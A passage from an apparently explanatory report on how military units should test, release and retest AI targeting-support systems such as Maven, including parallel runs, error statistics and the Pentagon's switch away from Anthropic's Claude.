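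The comparison with a dog and its handler fits Maven less well. Companies such as OpenAI and Google train the language models, and Maven's 100,000 users can't all take part in the training. A dog also stays the same dog for years, whereas Hegseth's strategy calls on suppliers to make new models available to the forces within 30 days of public release. A handler who received a new dog every few months would never get to know one. Wood himself points out that a networked system, unlike a dog, can repeat one mistake on many machines at once. For the same reason, a second analyst who consults the same model is a poor check on the first.

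The main disagreement is over hunches. Wood expects experienced handlers to develop reliable "gut feelings" and thinks these will be valuable when there is no time to check. A hunch that something is wrong is enough reason to stop a strike, because wrongly stopping one usually causes only a delay or a missed target, but a hunch isn't enough to approve a strike, since nobody else can check it. Familiarity can also make people confident without making them right, so a handler's feelings need to be recorded and compared with what turned out to be true, just as an analyst's judgements do.

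Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems cautiously, accepting more missed targets to get fewer false ones. A headquarters that wants 1,000 targets a day may choose the opposite setting. He concedes that explanations might help a handler who already knows the system well, or might weaken her instincts, and that only experiments with real teams can show which.

### Learning by using

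Requiring people to be good at using a system before it is deployed could deny them the practice they need. Balis and O'Neill, whose paper builds on a report by the defence company QinetiQ, argue that commanders and operators need experience as well as training before they know how to trust AI. Some officials already act on this view. One told Vincent about turning away staff who bring in work they haven't put through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn. But that official was talking about a general-purpose chatbot platform, where a bad draft wastes an hour.

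Operators do need a lot of practice, but they can get it without live targets. Live targeting is a poor way to learn because an analyst may never find out what was in the building. With recorded cases, she can find out in seconds. Evaluators can also add far more errors to the recordings than she would meet in service. Balis and O'Neill recommend more experimentation in training and exercises, which fits this approach.

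A unit can learn some things only in real operations, such as how an operator behaves after three uneventful weeks or when the enemy starts to adapt, so nobody can demand proof of them before deployment. The unit can instead treat the first weeks of deployment as a continuation of the test, with fewer targets, more second reviews and a weekly check of the logs.

### What the person who decides can choose

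There are usually options between full release and no release. Full release is reasonable if named operators have passed all three tests in the expected conditions, including the run under pressure, and the estimated number of wrong targets is within the limit the commander set beforehand. The unit should also have done at least as well with the system as with its present method, and the logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct a decision. Supplier demonstrations, high trust ratings and certificates of course attendance don't support full release.

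When the results are good for only some uses, the commander can release the system for those. The commander might allow it for vehicles in open country but not for buildings, or only for the analysts who passed. Another option is to let it check targets that people propose but not propose its own. The staff would then lose some time if it wrongly warned that a building may be a clinic, but they would be no worse off than before if it missed one, provided that they kept looking themselves. The evidence for a limited release has to show that the limits hold. Switching off a function is safer than forbidding it, because busy people will use whatever is on the screen.

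Running the system in parallel suits a unit that has not finished its tests. Staff decide in the old way, while others put the same cases through the new system and record what they would have decided. Nobody acts on the second set of decisions until the unit has compared it with the first. The Pentagon did something similar when it looked for replacements for Claude. According to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), heavy users of AI in five regional commands tried models from OpenAI and Google on a platform separate from Maven. This is a sensible way to compare models, but heavy users do not represent 100,000 others well, because they probably know more tricks and notice more faults.

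A parallel run needs a planned length. If a team approves no wrong targets in n cases, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases with no wrong approvals, or ten days at 30 cases a day. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, or 100 days. The unit also has to find out what was actually there in each case, and its staff have to do the work twice, so few units could keep this up during a campaign.

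Refusing deployment is right when nobody has a record of the system's errors in the conditions the unit expects, when operators still miss too many errors after more training, or when the unit does worse with the tool than without it. The person who refuses should write down what evidence would change the decision. The refusal should cover only the proposed use, because the same software may be good for other tasks, such as planning fuel.

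Often the person deciding on deployment will have no results because nobody ran the tests. For targeting, the default should then be to run the new system in parallel with the old method. One exception is a base under missile attack whose old method can't keep up. An officer who releases the system untested in such a case should sign for it by name, and the permission should expire on a set date within days.

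### What should trigger a retest

A change of people, system or task can put a pass out of date, but the unit doesn't have to repeat everything each time.

| What changed | What may no longer be true | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The operator knows which mistakes to look for | Cases where the old and new models give different answers |
| A data source | She knows how old the information is and where it came from | Cases with outdated or duplicate entries from the new source |
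| The theatre or season | The error record and the confidence scores apply | A new error record, then the tests of understanding and reliance |
| The task | The pass marks fit the harm that a mistake would do | All three tests, with new pass marks |
| The crew | Everyone at the desks has passed | All three tests for newcomers, and one exercise for the whole team |

A pass should also expire after a fixed period, because skills fade and enemies change their camouflage.

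The replacement of Claude shows that operators can face a change of model in the middle of a campaign. On 27 February, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline, and the war with Iran began the next day. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Stanley said in March it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic tools then in use in Iran.

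Officials gave different impressions of how much replacing Claude mattered. Michael argued in March that the four leading commercial models were proving largely interchangeable (Breaking Defense, 2026). By late May, a senior official was telling reporters that the models responded differently to the same prompts (The Star). Lauren Kahn, who worked on the aircraft-recognition experiments, told Scientific American that she feared a slightly higher risk of automation bias early in the transition (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Operators had learned Claude's faults by trial and error, and they might keep checking for those while the new model made different ones. After the switch, Palantir's Shyam Sankar claimed that it had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

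Michael and Kahn can both be right, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 100 of 1,000 stored cases wrong, and 40 of those errors are the same. An analyst has learned to catch 80% of the old model's errors, so she misses 20. With the new model, she catches 80% of the 40 familiar errors but only half of the 60 new ones. She now misses 8 + 30 = 38 errors, nearly twice as many, but a supplier who looked only at the software's accuracy could sincerely report that nothing had changed.

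The Pentagon declined to discuss the details of the transition with Scientific American, so outsiders can't tell whether it retested anyone. A retest needn't have taken long. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, the two models in the example disagree on 120 cases, 60 where only the old one is wrong and 60 where only the new one is. At two minutes each, an analyst could judge all 120 in four hours. Adding 120 ordinary cases, so that she doesn't expect an error every time, would bring the total to one working day. A unit that already has the stored cases could fit that into the 30 days Hegseth allows for a new model, or the six months he allowed for replacing Claude.
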